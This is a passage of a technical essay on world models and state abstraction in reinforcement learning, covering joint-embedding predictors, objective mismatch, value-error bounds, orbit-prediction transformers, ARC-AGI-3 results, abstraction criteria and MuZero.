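Joint-embedding models don't reconstruct images. They predict the output of their own encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned in this way from over a million hours of video. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, train a small version with a loss of roughly this form:

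$$\mathcal L_{\text{state}}=\ell\big(g(f(o_{\le t})),\ \mathrm{sg}[\bar f(o_{\le t+1})]\big).$$

The encoder $f$ computes features of the images so far, $g$ predicts the features of the next image, and $\ell$ measures the distance between the predicted and actual features. If training could freely adjust both the prediction and the target, it could reach zero loss by giving every image the same features. To discourage this, the target comes from $\bar f$, a slowly updated average of past encoders, and the operation sg (for "stop gradient") prevents training from moving the target towards the prediction. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, V-JEPA 2 could plan for robot arms in two laboratories that were new to it. The planner searched for actions whose predicted features were close to those of an image of the goal.

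A third approach models whole trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards that an agent passes through. It can treat a trajectory like a text and learn to predict each entry $x_{i+1}$ from the earlier ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}=-\sum_i\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a version of this loss to the actions only. Each step in its data also includes the amount of reward still to come. Given a high future reward, the network outputs the actions that went with such rewards in the data. Michael Janner and colleagues' Diffuser (2022) trains a network to remove noise added to a complete trajectory, so the network plans all the steps together. A successor, *Unified World Models* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), adds separate amounts of noise to a robot's actions and to the video of what follows.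 The same network can then propose actions, predict their effects or generate video, depending on which part starts out as noise.

### Why a better predictor can be a worse guide

In the warehouse example, the lamps carry 20 bits of noise per step, while position and battery level together take $\log_2 400\approx8.6$ bits. Suppose an encoder must compress each percept into 9 bits and is judged only on how well it reconstructs that percept. Storing nine of the lamps reduces the reconstruction loss by 9 bits, while storing position and battery level reduces it by only 8.6. The encoder with the lower loss is therefore useless for deliveries, because it stores only the lamps.

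David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who popularised the term "world models" in 2018, trained their encoder on single frames. It reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in one game but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the task in another.

Dreamer's loss is better in this respect. With $\beta=1$, storing the state of a random lamp lowers the reconstruction loss by one bit but raises the last term by one bit, because nothing could have predicted it. The position is largely predictable from the previous position and the action, so storing it lowers the reconstruction loss by several bits and adds few to the last term. A joint-embedding loss even favours dropping the lamps, since the network cannot predict them. But a detail that is easy to predict, such as a clock on the wall, may be useless, and an event that is hard to predict, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf,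 can be extremely important.

The size of the loss is also a poor guide to the quality of decisions. For example, suppose model A of the warehouse is wrong only about the lamps, giving each a 60 per cent chance of being on instead of 50. This adds 0.59 bits to its loss per step. Model B is wrong only about one doorway, where it gives a probability of 1/64 to getting through, although the robot always does. If the robot spends one step in 100 there, this adds an average of 0.06 bits per step. Model B has the lower loss, but a robot that plans with it will avoid the doorway, while one that plans with model A can deliver perfectly.

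Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020, after finding that more accurate one-step predictions did not always come with better control. Trajectory models have their own version of the problem. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. A network that has learned which actions accompany a reward of 1 will recommend the second action, which earns only 0.1 on average, because the network does not distinguish lucky outcomes from the results of good choices.

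Current systems still show the mismatch. Robot developers can test a policy inside a world model to run fewer trials on real hardware. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared these simulated trials with reference runs and found that a model could match the reference success rate and still be wrong about which failures occurred and when. The simulations also often understated how much a change in the scene affected success. Developers could use them to estimate whether a policy works, but could not rely on them to find out why it fails.

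A low average error can also hide conditions in which a model's forecasts are unreliable. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched five families of world models for valid starting points or action sequences that made their forecasts unreliable, and found them in all five. An agent that plans unintentionally conducts a similar search, because picking the plan with the highest predicted reward favors plans whose reward the model overestimates. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the model overestimates the reward of the plan that looks best by about 2.5 on average.

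Even a fairly good model can mislead an agent that uses it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examined an agent that answered questions about images and could query a world model. The agent mostly formed one hypothesis and requested a simulation to confirm it. If the hypothesis was wrong, a plausible simulation could lead the agent to keep it. The paper recommends simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best matches the observation.

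### How much value can a small error destroy?

The worst case follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but slightly wrong transitions. For every state and action, its probabilities $\hat P$ for the next state differ from the true probabilities $P$ by at most $e$, adding up the absolute differences. Fix a policy, and let $V$ be its true value and $\hat V$ its value according to the model. The reward now is the same in both, so

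$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s')-\hat P(s')\big]V(s').$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The first term is then at most $\gamma\Delta$ in size. In the second term, the differences $P-\hat P$ sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ changes nothing. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, so the second term is at most $\gamma e/(2(1-\gamma))$. Hence $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\gamma e/(2(1-\gamma))$, and therefore

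$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much value a single wrong transition can affect, and the other reflects the number of steps over which errors add up. An agent that uses the model to choose its policy can lose up to twice as much, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. The bound is then 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing about the agent's performance.

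The bound is pessimistic, but not extremely so. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down, which happens with probability 0.005 at each step, and the model leaves out breakdowns. The summed difference is 0.01. The model gives a value of 100, but the true value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.995)\approx66.9$, so the error is about 33.

Typical errors are smaller because most wrong predictions confuse states of similar value. If the possible next states differ in value by at most $D$, the same derivation gives a bound of $\gamma eD/(2(1-\gamma))$. Predicting the robot's position one cell too far along might change the state's value by 1, which lowers the bound from 49.5 to 0.5. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel. An agent that observes its state and replans after every action needs the model only to rank its next actions correctly.

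The lamps are the extreme case. Model A's mistake about them changes the probabilities of complete next states by about 0.69 in total. The general bound on the error in value exceeds 3,400, although the largest possible error is 100 and the actual error is zero. A measure of error that covers every detail of a state can therefore be useless for judging decisions. The game-playing program MuZero avoids this problem by learning to model only what affects rewards, values and the choice of moves.

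### Feeding predictions back in

A model that looks many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs. If each step adds an error $d$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the error after $k$ steps is

$$d\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})=d\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

If the model adds an error of $d$ at each step, the total error after 100 steps is about 2,600 times $d$ when $L=1.05$, but it never exceeds 10 times $d$ when $L=0.9$. Compounding is therefore a serious problem only if the model amplifies its errors.

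Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show both cases with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on simulated orbits, gave them 50 positions of a planet and let them generate the next 50. The first error was small, but the predicted planet often soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely solved the problem, because the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong positions. Moderate noise worked best, since too much drowned out the signal.

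Christou and colleagues compared two ways to forecast a pendulum's motion. Both models start from two images and predict 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The small V-JEPA 2 model repeatedly predicts features and estimates the angle from them. Its root-mean-square error in the angle was 50 degrees. The other model estimates the angle and speed from the first two images, then applies learned equations of motion. Its error was 13 degrees. For a pendulum with friction, the errors were 65 degrees for the V-JEPA 2 model and 3 degrees for the other.

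The two models produced identical forecasts of the features, so the improvement came entirely from not using those forecasts. But it also depended on extra information, because the equations were fitted to labelled accelerations. In a control experiment with the same labels, a network that did not model energy did nearly as well, at 14 degrees against 12. The V-JEPA 2 model had been trained from scratch on only 200 short simulations, so its drift is weak evidence about the full-sized model. The comparison still shows that a forecast can fail because of the representation used to compute each step, even if the starting information is good enough.

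### Orbits without Newton

A model with low error over long forecasts might still not have learned how its world works. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' motion by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of force explained the ellipses and also applied to cannonballs and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether what a trained sequence model learns is more like Kepler's knowledge or Newton's.

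Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets, 20 billion tokens in total. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variance on new systems. Its squared error was about 2,000 times larger when predicting a hundred steps ahead than when predicting one, but a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet wouldn't move.

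Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force for 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that already used these quantities should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

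They also retrained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not depend on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple predictor, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the procedure was able to find the correct law.

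Three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a related task. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force sizes at the rest. The prompt did not identify these numbers as forces. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this part of the evidence is dated.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to dividing the coordinates into bins. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data that they are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors explained only 86 per cent of its variance, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.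 With two positions, a linear readout from the network's internal activity matched the force almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.999$). With 100 positions, $R^2$ was only about 0.9, but the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

This shows the original failure was avoidable, but it doesn't refute the original result. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network used them on a new task. The newer data are also easier because every system has the same sun in the same place, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's position.

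Christou and colleagues kept the bins and added other training signals. Having the network also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 over five training runs. When the inputs included the planets' speeds and masses, the network with this extra signal did better than the one without it in only three of five runs. On the force task, the average agreement in direction, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for their best variant and 0.34 for the plain network. The additional structure helped, but their networks still fell well short of Newton's law.

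Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network made better forecasts than the Newtonian one, which may be the most instructive result for agents. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two, so training for prediction alone did not favor Newton's law. An agent can forecast orbits without that law, but it needs the law to steer a rocket between the planets, because no ellipse in its data describes a rocket with its engine on.

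### Why capable agents encode a world model

The rocket example suggests that variety of goals matters more than accuracy on one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by proving that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode the transition probabilities of its environment, however the agent was built.

They assume a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines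 an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot tries to push through a sticky door, and we don't know how often this works. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts: that at most $k$ succeed, or that more than $k$ do. Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. If it switches to the first goal when $k$ reaches about 70, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. Every state must be reachable because the robot has to be able to return to the door. For $P=0.7$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives an error bound below 0.07, which falls below 0.007 for goals a hundred times longer.

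Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem applies to agents that must succeed at many goals, which they receive as inputs. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect agent of this kind may contain no information about the transition probabilities. It also does not cover agents with a single long-term goal. AIQI, for example, can be near-optimal for its one reward signal by predicting only future reward, not percepts.

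The theorem also allows large relative errors in the probabilities of individual observations. In the warehouse, any particular pattern of 20 random lamps has a probability of about one in a million. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the permitted error is about 150 times that probability. Richens and colleagues point out that agents may leave out rare transitions. An agent that meets their standard for goals of this length could therefore be almost completely wrong about individual lamp patterns.

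Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and take this as a reason to build explicit world models. The conclusion follows under their assumptions if "model-free" means that the policy encodes no model. The recommendation follows less clearly, because if broad competence always brings a model with it, a designer could instead train for competence and let the model form by itself. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it doesn't cover agents that cannot see the full state.

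It does not contradict the orbit experiments either. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate predictor of the next state as a world model, and the orbit transformer comes close to being one. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to describe the world in terms that carry over to new questions.

### From under 1 to 62.7 per cent in six months

The strongest evidence that large networks can cope with unfamiliar worlds comes from a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, model the rules and plan. Members of the public could solve all the games, but according to The Decoder, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent at launch.

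ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness by September. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. In a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. When ARC Prize ran this second harness with Astra's highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

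Some reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8, which is still an eightfold increase. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had attributed much of Sol's difficulty to the loss of its earlier reasoning.

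With no reasoning but with its history preserved, Astra scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result with notes alone. In the Standard harness the model has to decide what to write down, so part of the gap may come from useful information that its notes leave out.

The notes are still very compact. One entry contains only the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faces, and that it is carrying nothing. Others record rules of the game or a planned sequence of moves. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra also wrote programs that modelled particular games and checked their predictions against what happened.

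These results show that a network can work out the rules of new games and write them down in a few symbols, which makes some pessimism from four years earlier out of date. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the poor transfer of learning agents to their inability to form sufficiently general abstractions, though they saw no barrier in principle. In one of their examples, food sits out of reach on a pillar, and the player can knock it down by pushing a box into the pillar. In the study they cite, 42 per cent of children aged six to ten solved this task, and none of the AI agents did.

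ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike a warehouse with people in it. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning behind the 99.9 per cent score, and a high score doesn't show how much training on similar games contributed to it.

### What would show that a network has a usable abstraction?

Networks group situations together without being instructed to, but the grouping reflects what they trained on. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of moves in Othello, a board game in which each move can flip many pieces. The networks' top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. This is a sensible abstraction for predicting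 legal moves but not for counting pieces.

To test for a particular abstraction $\phi$, Vafa and colleagues retrain many copies of a network on small sets of examples with random labels that depend only on the abstract state. They then ask two things about its answers $\hat m$ to new inputs:

$$\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],\qquad 1-\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big].$$

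The first number is high if the network gives the same answer whenever only irrelevant details differ. The second is high if it can give different answers for different abstract states. Both are needed because a network that always answers "yes" scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. In the warehouse, switching lamps should not change the answer, but moving the robot should be able to.

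On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves had not helped. Yet the trained network was much better at learning new facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces (95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one). Across five types of trained network, those with better test scores also tended to do better on such tasks, but the transformer's results show that a network can fail the test and still have learned something useful. The test may be too strict, because its labels are random and so don't favour any natural feature of the board.

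Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence than either low prediction loss or a readout from the network's internal activity. The evidence is stronger still if an experimenter can change the supposed abstraction and see the effect. With Astra's notes, an experimenter could first give a fresh copy of the model only the notes and the current screen, and check whether it continues to play as well as before. The experimenter could then change one rule in the notes, at a point in the game where the screen does not reveal the change, and check whether the next moves follow the new rule.

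## Which details can an agent ignore without acting worse?

Astra's notes leave out almost everything on the screen, just as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella ignores most facts about the world. Many such omissions do no harm. Leonard Savage asked in 1954 when a coarse description leads to the same decision as a complete one. The theory of state abstraction later gave precise answers for agents that make many decisions in a row.

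### Small worlds

Savage's theory of expected utility starts from an extreme idealisation in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, once and for all. Modica (1991) quotes and criticises this idealisation in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*. The states of the world in this *grand decision* leave out nothing relevant, whereas real decisions take place in *small worlds*, which neglect some of the distinctions between those states. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage considered his theory valid only in small worlds, where one can always look before one leaps, and not in large worlds, where there are bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

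For a single decision, it is easy to see when the two descriptions agree. Let each coarse state $s$ contain several detailed states $x$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,u(x,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\Big[\sum_{x\in s}P(x\mid s,a)\,u(x,a)\Big],$$

so the coarse calculation is correct if it gives each coarse state the average utility of its detailed states. Suppose a robot needs a lift that is busy. The wait is one minute in three cases out of four and nine minutes in the fourth, so the average is three. A robot that stores only "busy: three minutes" has the right expected waiting time.

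But the figure of three minutes came from the detailed description, and the robot cannot check it with the coarse one. The figure can also go out of date. After two minutes of waiting, only the nine-minute case is left, so the robot has seven more minutes to wait. If its description of the world still contains only "busy", it will keep expecting a three-minute wait.

Savage was dissatisfied with his own account because he saw no way to verify that a small world was adequate without taking the grand world much too seriously. Later writers disagreed about how to respond. The encyclopedia article *Savage, Leonard James* describes James Joyce's version of the theory, in which an option's expected utility stays the same however the states are divided. Modica gives up the comparison with the grand decision, since people are often unaware of the distinctions they leave out and can only suspect that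 something is missing. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats a small-world analysis as an argument by analogy with a game of chance, an analogy that may or may not be convincing. A robot's designer is in a better position than Savage's decision maker, because the robot's raw sensor readings provide a finer description to compare with.

### Five criteria for merging states

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates the map $\phi$ from states to abstract states with an agent in a wide hallway whose exit is at the far end. The agent can ignore its sideways position, which reduces a grid of $N\times M$ cells to $M$ abstract states.

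To plan with abstract states, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for them. It gets these by giving each detailed state a weight $w(x)$, with the weights in each group adding up to one. Leaving out the dependence of the reward on the next state, the merged problem is

$$R_\phi(s,a)=\sum_{x\in s}w(x)R(x,a),\qquad T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{x\in s}w(x)\sum_{x'\in s'}T(x'\mid x,a).$$

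The weights correspond to the three-in-four and one-in-four chances in the lift example, and they cause the same trouble if they are wrong. Abstractions are safest when the weights make no difference.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five criteria for merging states from strictest to loosest. Any abstraction that satisfies one criterion also satisfies the looser ones, and looser criteria allow more merging.

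| What merged states must have in common | Does solving the merged problem give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probabilities of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

The top criterion is often called *bisimulation*, although *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats bisimulation as slightly looser. The second criterion must be restricted to policies that treat merged states alike. Otherwise, a policy that turned left whenever a certain lamp was on could give two merged states different values.

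Each criterion in the table permits mergers that the one above it does not. Two aisles may lead to different loading bays, but if the bays are equally far away and equally useful, every action can have the same optimal value in both aisles. The robot can then merge the aisles under the third criterion, even if it still distinguishes between the bays. If a wrong turn wastes one minute in the first aisle and ten in the second, the robot can't merge the aisles under the third criterion. It still can under the fourth, because a robot that never takes the wrong turn doesn't need to know how bad it would be.

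The last criterion can make an agent act worse, even though the states it merges share a best action. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into an aisle where it can deliver a parcel worth 1, or right into an aisle where it can deliver one worth 10. The best action in both aisles is to deliver, so the robot merges them, and both turns now lead to the same abstract state. If turning left saves battery worth 0.1, the solution of the merged problem is to turn left, and the robot earns 1.1 instead of 10.

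The merged description can still express the optimal policy, which is to turn right and then deliver. This probably explains an apparent conflict in Abel's dissertation. A table there lists the last criterion with zero value loss, but according to a theorem, the criterion does not always preserve the optimal policy. The table seems to be about the best policy that the abstract states can express, while the theorem seems to be about the policy that an agent finds by solving the merged problem.

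A learner that merges all states into one can choose the wrong action even when the same action is best in every state. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes a world with a poor state and a rich one. Action $\alpha$ earns 1/6 in the poor state and 1 in the rich one, and always leads to the poor state. Action $\beta$ earns 0 in the poor state and 1/2 in the rich one, and leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that cares only about its next reward should always choose $\alpha$. But if the agent merges the states and tries each action for a long time, $\alpha$ earns 1/6 per step, because the agent is nearly always in the poor state, while $\beta$ earns an average of 1/4, so the agent settles on $\beta$. This example works for discount factors below 2/5, and Hutter notes that other examples work for every discount factor.

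### The warehouse without its lamps

The warehouse robot's 100 positions, 4 battery levels and 20 lamps give $100\times4\times2^{20}=419{,}430{,}400$ states. Visiting each once, at one per second, would take more than 13 years. Without the lamps there are 400 states, and visiting them all would take less than seven minutes.

The robot loses nothing by ignoring the lamps, and the proof needs only the definition of the problem. Let $y$ stand for position and battery level together, and $l$ for the pattern of lamps. The lamps do not affect the task, so the reward is $R(y,a)$ and the transition probability is a product:

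$$T(y',l'\mid y,l,a)=T_0(y'\mid y,a)\,L(l'\mid l).$$

The probability of reaching the group $y'$ is the sum of $T_0(y'\mid y,a)\,L(l'\mid l)$ over all lamp patterns $l'$. The factors $L(l'\mid l)$ add up to one, so this sum is $T_0(y'\mid y,a)$ for every current lamp pattern $l$. States that differ only in their lamps therefore meet the strictest criterion.

It remains to show that their values agree too. Let $Q^*$ be the optimal action values in the full problem and $q$ those in the problem with 400 states. They satisfy

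$$Q^*(y,l,a)=R(y,a)+\gamma\sum_{y'}T_0(y'\mid y,a)\sum_{l'}L(l'\mid l)\max_{a'}Q^*(y',l',a'),$$

$$q(y,a)=R(y,a)+\gamma\sum_{y'}T_0(y'\mid y,a)\max_{a'}q(y',a').$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^*(y,l,a)$ and $q(y,a)$ anywhere. The two maxima then differ by at most $\Delta$. Averaging cannot increase this difference, and the discount factor reduces it, so $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta$. Since $\gamma$ is below one, $\Delta$ must be zero. The best action for each of the 400 states is therefore the best action for all 1,048,576 lamp patterns that go with it. (Hutter uses the same argument for whole histories.)

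The proof doesn't require the lamps to be random. They could follow a timer or spell out messages. But if one lamp showed whether the charger was free, it would help predict what happens when the robot drives there, so the robot would have to keep that lamp in its description, for a total of 800 states.

### States that are nearly alike

In practice, two situations rarely match exactly. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that merging only exact matches doesn't help if there are none, and studies merging similar situations instead.

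Suppose an agent merges states only if the optimal value of each action differs between them by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the action values $q$ of the merged problem and the true values $Q^*$. Averaging over a group changes a value by at most $\varepsilon$, and errors in the values of later states add at most $\gamma\delta$. Hence $\delta\le\varepsilon+\gamma\delta$, which means that $\delta\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent picks the action with the highest $q$. At worst $q$ is too high by $\delta$ for this action and too low by $\delta$ for the best one, so a single choice can lose $2\delta$. Such losses can recur at every step, which brings in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

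$$V^*(x)-V^{\phi}(x)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V^\phi$ is the value of the policy the agent gets from the merged problem. Hutter proves that the bound holds for any choice of weights.

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the agent can lose at most 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of 100, the agent would have to merge only states whose action values agree to within 0.00005. The previous section's bound on the damage from errors in a one-step model grows in the same way as $\gamma$ approaches one.

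Part of the problem is that the agent has to compute action values from a model that merges the states in each group. If it had the true action values of one state in each group and used them for the whole group, the loss would be at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 out of 100 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Similarity alone also doesn't divide states into groups. If three states have values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 times $\varepsilon$, the middle one is within $\varepsilon$ of both others, but those two differ by more than $\varepsilon$. An agent can avoid this problem by rounding all values to a grid and merging states with the same rounded value, but it will then sometimes separate states whose values are almost identical but round differently.

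### Grouping histories by value

Hutter applied this rounding to complete histories, grouping histories together if their optimal action values round to the same numbers. He called the result *extreme state aggregation* because it can merge situations that have nothing in common except how much reward the agent can still get from each action.

The groups usually aren't Markov, since the probabilities of what comes next depend on which history the agent is really in. Hutter's main finding is that this does not matter. In an example of his with four states, the agent's actions have no effect. With $\gamma=0.5$ the numbers are:

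| State | Group | Reward | Chance that the next state is in the low group | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | Low | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | High | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| D | High | 5/6 | 1/2 | 4/3 |

A and B lead to quite different futures. A gives no reward and always leads to the high group, so its value is $0+0.5\times\tfrac43=\tfrac23$. B gives a reward of 1/6 and leads to either group with equal probability, so its value is $\tfrac16+0.5\times1=\tfrac23$. If the agent merges A and B with equal weights, the merged model has a 1/4 chance of staying in the low group, which is wrong for both. The merged value is still 2/3 whatever the weights, because A and B both have value 2/3.

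Since rewards are bounded, so are the action values, and a bounded range contains only finitely many grid cells. If the agent accepts a loss of at most $\varepsilon'$ and chooses the grid accordingly, the number of groups is at most

$$\Big(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\Big)^{|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The number of states in the environment does not appear in this formula. The limit would be the same for a warehouse with a thousand lamps, or for a world in which the whole past matters. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this the most remarkable aspect of such abstractions.

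The limit on the number of groups is remarkable in principle, but it is large. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an accepted loss of 1 out of 10, the formula gives 3,000 cells per action. That makes 9 million groups for two actions and 81 trillion for four, so for a robot that can move in four directions, the limit is far above the 419 million states it started with. Grouping histories by their best action and its value would need far fewer groups, because the number of actions would no longer be an exponent. Hutter proved that this works if the values within a group agree exactly, but his paper left open whether it works when they agree only approximately. According to *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a small number of groups is necessary for fast learning but not sufficient.

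### Value equivalence

Instead of merging states, a designer can keep them all and allow the model to be wrong about them wherever the errors do not affect planning. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning consists largely of *Bellman updates*, which replace the estimated value of each state with the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

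$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

A model with updates $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V.$$

For example, suppose a slippery floor carries the robot one or three cells forward with equal probability, and the model always predicts two. The model never predicts the right cell, but its updates are exact for any function $v$ that rises by the same amount with every cell. They are wrong if a charger makes the cell three ahead especially valuable.

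$\mathcal V$ therefore determines what the model may get wrong. If $\mathcal V$ contains only functions of position and battery level, the model can predict that all the lamps will be off forever. The model has to get every transition probability right if $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal V$ contains, for every state, the function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The merged model of A, B, C and D is value equivalent for the true value function, but not for most others. With $v=0$, for instance, the update is just the reward, and the merged model gives A and B the same reward although their rewards differ.

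Grimm argues that a model should use its limited capacity for whatever affects planning, and compares models trained this way with models trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded data. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly criticises classical model learning for ignoring what the model is for.

### MuZero

The best-known model of this kind belongs to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) explains how it works. One network turns the recent screens into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but over hidden states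 rather than simulated percepts. The action probabilities steer the search towards promising moves.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the recorded actions to the second network one after another, and compares its predictions with what happened. Leaving out weights and a penalty for large parameters, the loss is

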